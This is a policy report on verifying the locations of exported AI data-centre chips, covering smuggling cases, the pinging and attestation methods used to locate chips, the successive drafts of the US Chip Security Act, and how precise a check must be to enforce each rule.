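# How precisely AI chips must be located, and what location checks reveal about their users

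## What a location check on an AI chip is for

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. This report covers data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 and its faster successor, the B200, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, not the cards in gaming computers. A manufacturer fits several chips, often eight, into a server, and a data centre holds racks of these servers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. A location check is any procedure that gives someone outside the building evidence of where a given chip is.

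The demand for such checks comes from export control. US law lets the government require a licence to export certain goods, and to ship them between foreign countries if they depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules, issues the licences and investigates breaches. In October 2022 it extended the rules to advanced AI chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier AI models need, for both military and civilian purposes.

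BIS has changed the rules several times since. The latest version, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or party its export authorisation does not allow. Whether a chip's location is lawful can therefore depend on which side of a border it is on, and BIS has no routine way to check this after the chip has shipped. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made this complaint in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Members of Congress had recently introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

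### From the designer to the data centre

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California. A contract manufacturer in Asia makes it, and a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo installs it in a server. The builder may sell the server directly to the operator, the company that will run it, or to a distributor. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), there are only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors seldom deal with operators. They sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world, and the resellers sell to operators. The operator uses the chip itself or rents out time on it.

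Each of those sales is a chance for the chip to be diverted. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that manufacturing outside the United States gives American law enforcement less opportunity to notice a diverted chip or intervene. Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. BIS interprets "knowledge" broadly, so a seller that sees warning signs must inquire and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, but BIS would need their records, and perhaps inspections of their premises, to trace a chip they had handled. Avellar and Grunewald think this is impractical without help from the governments concerned.

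In a common pattern, a little-known company in a country with looser controls orders far more chips than its business could use and passes them on. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the servers that went to the alleged front company at $2.5 billion. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though other passages imply that more than half went there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) says the recipient was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country that has only a few hundred. The conspirators allegedly prepared for inspectors by setting out non-working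 replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

Other routes are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes over about half a year.

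Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected shipments. Those devices track a shipment in transit, while the checks that legislators and researchers now discuss concern the chip itself after installation. Most of these checks work only while the chip has power and a network connection.

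### How much diversion there is

The best current estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a single newer chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

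Epoch reached the estimate in two ways. On the supply side, it added up public allegations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for charges that may prove false or shipments that never arrived, and then scaled the result up to account for undetected schemes. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle. The supply side gave a median of about 530,000 and the demand side about 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since several cases appear in both sets of data. The supply-side range is wide mostly because no one can observe what share of diversion comes to light. Epoch puts that share between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

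Earlier work supports the same conclusion, with no more certainty. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Customs data also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with smugglers mislabelling servers as they leave Malaysia. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, says that chips are indisputably being diverted but that the volume is unknown, which seems right.

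### Owner, operator, end user, customer

None of these figures includes chips that stay outside China while Chinese companies use them over the internet. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why this distinction matters and how many parties can be involved with a single chip.

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that such rental was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. US officials suspected that some of the chips had physically gone to China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses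 had accounted for "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Megaspeed owned the chips, which it had bought, and operated the servers. Other firms owned at least some of the buildings. Two of the eight data-centre companies that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Export law focuses on the end user, the party that receives and uses the exported item, which was also Megaspeed. Alibaba was a customer, or tenant, that rented computing time and never took delivery of anything.

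A remote location check could have shown which of the 136,000 chips were running in Southeast Asia without a visit to each site. It would have returned nothing for chips in a warehouse, since an unplugged chip cannot reply, and it could not have distinguished a chip stored in Malaysia from one in a switched-off server in Shenzhen. It also would not have identified Alibaba. As a critique in Tech Policy Press points out, a GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in either case.

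BIS now regulates some of that rental business directly. The November 2026 rule also requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from using remote access through third countries to get round the limits on physical shipment. Compliance with that part of the rule depends on who the data centre's customers are, which only the operator's business records can establish. A location check instead helps to enforce the older prohibition on moving the hardware.

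### What a regulator might want to know

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early and detailed study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes several uses for location checks. Three of them involve establishing where a chip is, and they differ considerably in what the owner must reveal.

An exclusion proof shows that a chip is outside a forbidden territory. A chip in Osaka, for example, would have to show that it is not in China, but would not have to reveal where it is. IAPS treats this as the easier technical problem and thinks a solution is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

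A placement proof is evidence that a chip is where its owner declared it to be. It requires someone to keep a chip registry, a list that links each chip's identifier to its owner and its declared location. A placement proof can catch a move between two permitted countries, or between two sites in one country, which an exclusion proof would miss. But the owner must file an address and keep it current, and whoever holds the registry learns where the owner keeps its chips.

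*Where is the chip, if nobody declared anything?* Police looking for stolen chips would want to know this, and so would a regulator looking for large unreported clusters. This is the most demanding of the three questions. IAPS considers the search for clusters impractical if the reading is coarser than several kilometres. The study also says that its mechanisms allow no "invasive, unilateral monitoring" and only let owners make claims that others can verify. That is a fair description of exclusion and placement proofs, but it fits an open search poorly because the owner has made no claim to verify.

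### Why satellites and internet addresses fall short

Satellite positioning is a poor way to check an AI chip's location because the signals may not reach the chip and can be faked. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, typically to within 3 to 100 metres, and could send the result to a regulator. But the signals are faint, and a receiver on a chip might not detect them through the metal and radio interference in a data centre. Civilian signals are also unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. One research team built a working attack for about $200, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without triggering any alarm from its instruments. A smuggler would find this easier than the researchers did, because the smuggler controls the room the chip is in. Receivers that resist such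 attacks need extra antennas or sensors, for which an AI chip has little space, and the existing encrypted signals are reserved for military use.

Looking up an internet address is cheaper still. A regulator could use a public database to match the address from which a chip connects to a country. IAPS groups this with methods that locate a device by the phone masts or wifi networks around it. Those methods can locate a phone to within roughly 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but they require a radio antenna, which AI chips lack. An operator can easily defeat the address lookup by routing the chip's traffic through a relay in another country, so that the lookup returns the relay's location. One demonstration of an attack on this group of methods cost under $120. IAPS does not dismiss either approach, because a report that could be falsified may still be good enough for a closely supervised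 company with a reputation to lose, though not for smugglers.

Attention has therefore turned to signal delay. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance to the chip. A cheater can easily delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Making the reply arrive earlier is much harder, though unusually fast private lines leave some room for cheating. The drawback is limited precision, which IAPS puts at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and the number of nearby landmarks. CSET compared delay measurement with satellite and network methods, inventory software, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. Only delay measurement and in-person inspections met all four of its criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security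 and repeatability.

Timing alone proves only that something replied. It could be an ordinary computer in Singapore answering for a chip in Shenzhen, much as replica servers stood in for the real ones in the Super Micro case. Attestation addresses this with a statement, signed using a secret key inside the chip, that proves the chip's identity and the state of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Someone can move a sticker between machines in seconds, but needs specialised equipment to extract a key from the silicon. Combined with a registry that records where each chip belongs, a timed and signed reply is evidence about a particular chip. The industry is already moving towards such checks. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing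 to use its software for verifying the location and identity of their chips.

### Precision against disclosure

A check has to be precise enough to enforce the rule behind it. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 kilometres apart, and Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A reading with an error of 1,000 kilometres is too imprecise to distinguish between the places in either pair. Enforcement officials therefore have reason to want more landmarks, tighter limits and declared addresses.

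Companies have reason to want a check that discloses no more than the rule requires, because where they keep their chips, how many they have and when they move them are commercial secrets, and for some sites a security matter as well. Supporters of delay measurement point out that it is inherently coarse. Burga told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". That is true of the timing measurement itself, but attestation attaches the same permanent identity to every reading, and a registry links that identity to an owner and perhaps to a street address. If the address is recorded, an official with both records can take a reading that places a chip only in Malaysia, look up the chip, and find the building where its owner said it would be.

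## What US rules and bills require a check to show

The amount of this information that officials hold depends on what companies must file by law. As of 9 December 2026, no US statute required a location check on an exported AI chip. The most likely source of such a requirement was the Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Its drafters had rewritten it several times since May 2025. Early versions based a company's duties on the location on its export licence, while later versions used a list of forbidden countries.

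The published bills and amendments set no distance, resolution or maximum error. Anyone specifying a check has to infer the required precision from what the mechanism must verify, what triggers a report, and what the Commerce Department may record.

### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May. Representative Bill Huizenga's companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (H.R. 3447), is nearly identical. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, dates the House bill to 15 May in its entry *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025).

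Both bills would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on covered chips. The requirement would apply before export, re-export or in-country transfer. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, so it can happen without the chip moving. The bills define a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", which covers almost any safeguard. They do not define location verification, so the phrase would cover anything from proof that a chip is outside China to proof that it is in a particular rack.

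The bills identified the covered products by Export Control Classification Number, the code BIS uses to sort controlled goods. They listed chips under 3A090 and 3A001.z, computers and other products under 4A090 and 4A003.z, and their successor categories. They made no exception for chips meant for use outside data centres.

The reporting duty fell on anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export or transfer a covered chip. That person would have to report promptly to the Under Secretary who heads BIS on obtaining "credible information" of any of the following:

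- the chip was in "a location other than the location specified in the application";
- someone had diverted it to a user other than the one in the application;
- someone had tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or deceiving the location check.

The duty covers events that a country-level check cannot detect. Suppose a licence names a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the operator moves the servers to Kuala Lumpur. An exclusion proof would give the same result before and after the move, while a sufficiently precise placement proof would reveal it. If the operator instead sold the servers to another company without moving them, no location check would detect the sale, however precise it was.

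However, the duty to report begins only when the licence-holder has credible information, and the bills do not require anyone to look for it. A licence-holder that received only exclusion proofs would not learn of the move to Kuala Lumpur from them, and so would have nothing to report. The 2025 bills therefore made site and user information legally useful but did not clearly require the check to produce it. BIS could have required more in its regulations, since the obvious location to verify is the one on the licence.

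The bills also let the Commerce Department keep a registry of covered chips, including "the location and current end-user of each such product", and require licence-holders to supply the information. A country might be enough for the location entry, but the registry also needs the end user's name, which can't be determined by measuring signal delay.

### Four ways to comply

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, kept the broad definition of a mechanism and added examples. ("ANS" stands for an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text.) The examples were:

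- periodic audits or inventories at "the end-user's approved destination";
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries that all the chips are accounted for, provided they keep continuous and secure control of them;
- "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark;
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce finds can achieve "geolocation verification with significant confidence".

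These methods produce different evidence. An auditor needs a street address and can compare serial numbers with a list. A certification is a statement to the government that no chips are missing, and it need not include any addresses. A ping gives a limit on how far a chip is from a landmark. Since the department may choose among these methods, it could carry out the act without pinging any chips. The usual shorthand for the bill, "chip tracking", is therefore somewhat misleading.

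Audits can also be evaded. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that smugglers would also set up decoys for the auditors to find.

The July draft doubled the deadline to one year and let the department confine the requirement to chips marketed for AI data centres. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) followed, a discussion draft dated 29 August that Huizenga prepared for that year's defence bill. It called for a mechanism that "permits location verification", whereas earlier texts used "implement". Under a literal reading, a chip would comply if someone could check its location, even if nobody did. The record requirement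 was also unsettled, as a bracketed question in the text shows: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

Both drafts kept the reporting triggers from May, so a licence-holder would still have had to report a chip at the wrong site or with the wrong user.

### From the licensed location to the forbidden country

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The main requirement no longer contains the phrase "implementing location verification", although Representative John Moolenaar credited the bill with exactly that in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). According to Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the clauses at length, the new test is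 "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to "destinations of concern".

The trigger for a report also changed. The Commerce Department would have to write a rule requiring companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to such a destination. Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also trigger a report.

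This test is looser than the 2025 text about where a chip is, but stricter about missing evidence. Moving a chip from Johor to Kuala Lumpur, or selling it to another Malaysian operator, would no longer trigger a report. A chip that stopped responding might trigger one, even without evidence that it had moved. An exclusion proof suits this test well.

Huizenga's next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is dated 28 June 2026. He offered it as an addition to the new defence bill. It defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or any other country the Secretary chooses. The definition does not include sites or companies. In the catch-all category of mechanism, the amendment also replaces "geolocation verification" with a demonstration that the chip has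 not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

Location alone doesn't show whether a chip is in China "illegally", because the US still allows some of Nvidia's H200 chips into the country case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A lawfully exported H200 in Shanghai would always fail an exclusion proof for China. To tell it from a smuggled one, an official would need to know which chip had replied and what its licence allowed.

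| Version | What the mechanism must do | Deadline after enactment | Who must report, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, May 2025 | "implement location verification" | 180 days | Licence-holders, on credible information of a wrong location, wrong user or tampering |
| Draft, July 2025 | "implement location verification" | One year | As in May 2025 |
| Draft, August 2025 | "permits location verification" | One year | As in May 2025 |
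| Committee substitute, March 2026 | Enable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | One year | Persons covered by a compulsory reporting rule, when a mechanism fails to rule out such diversion or there is evidence of tampering |
| Amendment, June 2026 | As in March 2026, as far as this fits the department's own recommendations | One year | As in March 2026, but the reporting rule is optional |

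The June amendment leaves much more to the Commerce Department than the March text did. The department would recommend mechanisms to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. That rule "may include a reporting requirement", which the March text made compulsory. The amendment does not specify who would have to report, but requires the department to seek comments on which categories of people to cover. The department could also vary the mechanism by region and by company. For example, it might accept certifications from an American cloud company in Japan but require pings from chips that a little-known reseller had supplied in Malaysia.

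The amendment covers products under 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related or equivalent categories, but only those designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips whose main function is routing network traffic.

The June amendment would still let the Secretary record each chip's location and current end user, and verify ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". The May 2025 bills would let the department demand information only from holders of licences or other authorisations. The June amendment extends this to anyone who helps to design, make, sell, guard, oversee, distribute or export a chip, or to transfer it under licence. That would cover Nvidia, a server builder and a distributor, and probably the company guarding the building too.

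At minimum, the June text requires a check to show which country a chip is in, but the department could use its other powers to build a site-level register from company filings. Rehman thinks leaving the register optional is a mistake, because its records would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. The register would normally name the operator but not the operator's customers, so in the Megaspeed case it would list Megaspeed and omit Alibaba.

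### Kill switches, hardware changes and confidentiality

The May 2025 bills placed no limit on mechanisms that interfere with a chip's operation. They also directed the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. A kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, would have been an obvious candidate for the second study.

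The July draft removed both topics and added an interpretive clause, which the August draft and the June amendment keep. Under the June wording, nothing in the measure directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working, or work differently, outside an approved area. The clause means no one can read the act as an order to require kill switches, but it doesn't ban them, and the June amendment leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

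The 2025 drafts likewise contained no mandate for a "hardware-based location verification mechanism". The June amendment instead excludes a mandate for a mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". This clarification helps designers of location checks, because timing a reply and signing it with a key already in the chip relies on hardware without changing it.

Every draft keeps physical inspection as an option. The drafts from July 2025 onwards don't specify how often audits must happen, the minimum notice, or what share of chips an auditor must examine.

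Confidentiality gets less attention. The May bills required the Secretary to "prioritize confidentiality" only when adding a later set of mechanisms to the basic location check, not in the basic check itself or the register. From July 2025 the drafters expanded the requirement to the "mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but the June amendment still applies it only to later enhancements.

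Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licensing information from public disclosure, and the June amendment would also extend it to chip security. This would protect an operator from a competitor's request for government records, but it would not settle which officials could consult the register. The May bills, the 2025 drafts and the June amendment contain no retention period for location records and no rule on passing them to other governments. Critics' privacy objections are largely about these gaps. The June amendment does direct the department to invite comments on secure information sharing and to work out how its rules would apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws.

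### Feasibility and cost

Most versions limit the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, and the August draft applies the same limit to "technology". Industry has disputed whether any location check meets that limit. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia plans to require location software from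 some foreign cloud companies, which makes it hard to argue that the industry can't carry out a coarse check.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), published on 1 May, estimates that the committee's March substitute would cost the government $12 million over 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. This would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time BIS employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. These tasks do not include running a network of landmarks, so the estimate does not cover the cost of a government-operated location service.

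It also covers little of industry's costs. The office found that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but that mandate is only the duty to supply information on request. Exporters already need a licence for these chips and have no right to be granted one, so the office does not count new licence conditions as a mandate. The finding therefore excludes the cost of fitting, operating and auditing the mechanisms. The office also expected BIS to deny more licences under the bill, but very few additional people to face penalties.

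### Duties that do not depend on the bill

BIS already collects detailed information from some data centres. Under its validated end-user programme, which it extended to data centres in 2024, an operator that passes a security review can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each export. In return, the operator must keep an inventory of the chips, report to BIS and accept on-site reviews. These duties apply to a named operator at a particular site, and BIS also considers the centre's customers when it vets an applicant. An inventory is more precise than any landmark reading, but it depends on the operator counting honestly between inspections. The Chip Security Act's audits and inventories would extend much the same approach to operators outside the programme.

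The November 2026 rule requires two kinds of information from exporters. Its country-based licence requirement depends on where the chip is going and where the buyer is headquartered, and a location check could later help confirm the destination. The remote-access provision covers who the data centre's customers are, where their parent companies are based, and roughly how much computing they use. Exporters could therefore need a licence to supply a data centre in Johor even if it passed every location check in the Chip Security Act.

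The June amendment does little to close this gap. Its opening study would look for mechanisms that could show whether someone had illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law, and its best chance was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other China-related export-control measures to the defence bill, a move that Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes as an escalation of the technology rivalry. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. By mid-October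 the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to attaching the three measures to the defence bill. He signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Four days later, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quoted Senator Jim Banks as saying that export-control legislation from Cotton and others was "baked into" the bill.

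The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, says the bill is more than 4,000 pages long and would require companies to strictly track where chips go, to prevent smuggling. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. The report said a vote was possible that week. Both chambers still had to pass the text and send it to the president.

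## Choosing the precision: country, city or site

A location check is precise enough if its error is smaller than the distance from the chip to the nearest place where the chip would break the rule. The error allowed by "country-level" precision, which supporters of location checks often promise, therefore depends on where the chip is and which countries are off limits. A check can be off by well over a thousand kilometres and still show that a chip in Singapore is not in China. Showing that the same chip is not across the strait in Malaysia requires an error below about 20 kilometres if the chip is in the city centre, and below a kilometre or so if it is on the island's northern shore.

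Both questions arise under actual or proposed US rules. The June version of the Chip Security Act concerns China and other forbidden countries. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also generally requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia. A Singaporean operator could therefore break the law by moving its servers across the causeway to Johor.

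### From the map to a number

The table shows how large an error each kind of check can tolerate. Distances are straight-line and rounded. The figures for Kaliningrad, Qingdao and the undeclared cluster come from IAPS.

| What the check must show | Distance to the nearest relevant city or site | Distance from the city centre to the border |
|---|---|---|
| A chip in Singapore is not in China | 2,000 km (Sanya) | 2,000 km (Hainan coast) |
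| A chip in Seoul is not in China | 600 km (Qingdao) | 360 km (Yalu river) |
| A chip in Gdansk is not in Russia | 100 km (Kaliningrad) | 65 km (Vistula Spit) |
| A chip in Singapore is not in Malaysia | 25 km (Johor Bahru) | 20 km (Johor Strait) |
| A chip has not moved between two sites in one city | 1 to 30 km | – |
| A chip is at its declared site | Under 1 km | – |
| Where an undeclared cluster is | A few km | – |

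The distance between cities is the right measure if the only realistic destination is a large data centre. The distance to the border is safer, because a smuggler can install a few racks in a border town. Qingdao is 600 kilometres from Seoul, but the Chinese bank of the Yalu is only about 360. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post about checking chip locations, gives a similar figure of 385 kilometres for the distance to China across North Korea. The Singapore figure leaves out the reefs that China occupies in the South China Sea, the nearest about 1,300 kilometres away.

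The required precision also depends on which countries are forbidden. The June version covers every country under a US arms embargo, including North Korea, about 40 kilometres from central Seoul, and Myanmar, roughly 150 kilometres from Bangkok. Read literally, it would require a check in Seoul to be nine times as precise as one that only had to rule out China. In a worked example for Tokyo, IAPS excludes North Korea because it is so cut off from the global internet that a fast reply from there is extremely unlikely. That seems reasonable, but a regulator who agrees should write the exception into the specification. Otherwise honest operators in Seoul may fail the check because they are close to North Korea, even though nobody expects to find their chips there.

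The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that delay measurement can achieve country-level precision without hardware changes. This is easy to believe for Singapore and China but less certain near a border. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracy achievable in and around controlled countries as an open research question. It suggests that satellite links could supplement the internet for chips near those countries' borders, although the operator would probably have to install antennas.

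The distances in the table also assume that a landmark is next to the chip. A more distant landmark leaves less room for error. Let *x* be the distance from the landmark to the chip and *b* the distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden territory. The distance bound can't be less than *x*, because the chip is that far away, and it must be less than *b* to rule the territory out. The room for error is therefore *b − x*.

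A landmark in Kuala Lumpur can show that a chip in Singapore is outside China, because the chip is about 300 kilometres from the landmark and China is about 1,870, a margin of more than 1,500 kilometres. It cannot show that the chip is outside Malaysia, since any circle drawn around Kuala Lumpur contains part of Malaysia. IAPS thinks that several landmarks each would cover North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. It expects East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia to need one for each major city or subregion. It estimates that ruling out restricted countries would take several dozen landmarks at most worldwide. Distinguishing Singapore from Johor, or one site from another, would require landmarks much closer together.

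### Whether ruling out China is enough

There is a good case for requiring only an exclusion proof under a rule against smuggling, because the rule exists to keep chips out of China. A chip running in Shenzhen will fail the proof however many resellers handled it, and so will a chip whose new owner keeps it off the network. The regulator can therefore tell that something is wrong without tracing the chip's route.

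An exclusion proof is also harder to cheat than a general attempt to find a chip. A dishonest operator can delay replies to make a chip's position more uncertain. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that the regulator can assume the chip is in a forbidden place whenever a reading fails to rule that out, so delay works against the operator. IAPS adds that this narrower task needs simpler algorithms and landmark layouts. It also discloses less, as supporters point out in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

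Supporters do not all want the same check. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill requires companies to verify that chips "remain in authorized locations". If an authorised location is the site on the licence, a chip that moved from Johor to Kuala Lumpur would fail this test but pass the one in the June version. BIS once took a middle position. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a special authorisation for "National Validated End Users", whose applicants had to be able to verify that chips had not left the destination country. BIS named delay measurement as one possible method. For a chip in central Singapore, this check requires about a hundred times the precision needed to show that the chip is not in China. The authorisation was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and formally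 rescinded in November 2026.

IAPS sees clear advantages in the finest possible resolution, especially for finding large clusters and for places near borders, but acknowledges drawbacks for privacy and sensitive data. Finer readings might also give enforcers an earlier warning. An exclusion proof fails only when the chip is already in China or has stopped replying, and by then US officials may have no way to recover it. A finer check could reveal an unexplained move of chips within Malaysia while Malaysian police could still seize them, and could point to the shipping firm or shell company responsible.

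That advantage is limited to chips that run somewhere on the way to China. Servers that go there straight from a front company's warehouse never come online in between, so the regulator gets no location reports from the journey, however precise the check. For the ban on moving chips to China, an exclusion proof therefore detects most of what a finer check would and burdens the operator less. Other rules are harder to enforce with an exclusion proof.

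### Resale within a permitted country

Suppose an operator with a licence to run servers in Johor Bahru sells them to a company in Kuala Lumpur. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule covers transfers within Malaysia as well as shipments to it, so the sale may need its own licence even though the chips never leave the country. Proof that the chips are not in China would not detect the sale.

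A reading accurate to 100 kilometres would reveal the move, since the two cities are about 300 kilometres apart. If the buyer were across town in Johor Bahru, the reading would have to be accurate to a few kilometres. Location checks would not detect a sale that left the servers in place. Finer precision therefore helps detect resale only when the machines move, which they often will when the seller is a front company with no real data centre.

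It also helps only if someone knows where each chip should be. A reading in Kuala Lumpur means little to an official who has no record that the chip belongs in Johor. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing and checking every chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands several times. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. If each owner kept its own records instead, a seller and buyer could hide a transfer by not updating them.

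Operators could reveal some moves without giving an address. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a scheme in which neighbouring machines keep contacting one another to confirm that they are still together. If someone removed one server from a site in Saudi Arabia and plugged it in elsewhere, it would lose contact with its neighbours. The scheme is well suited to catching theft or the sale of part of a cluster, but an operator that sold the whole cluster could move all the machines together and still pass the check.

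### Barred companies outside China

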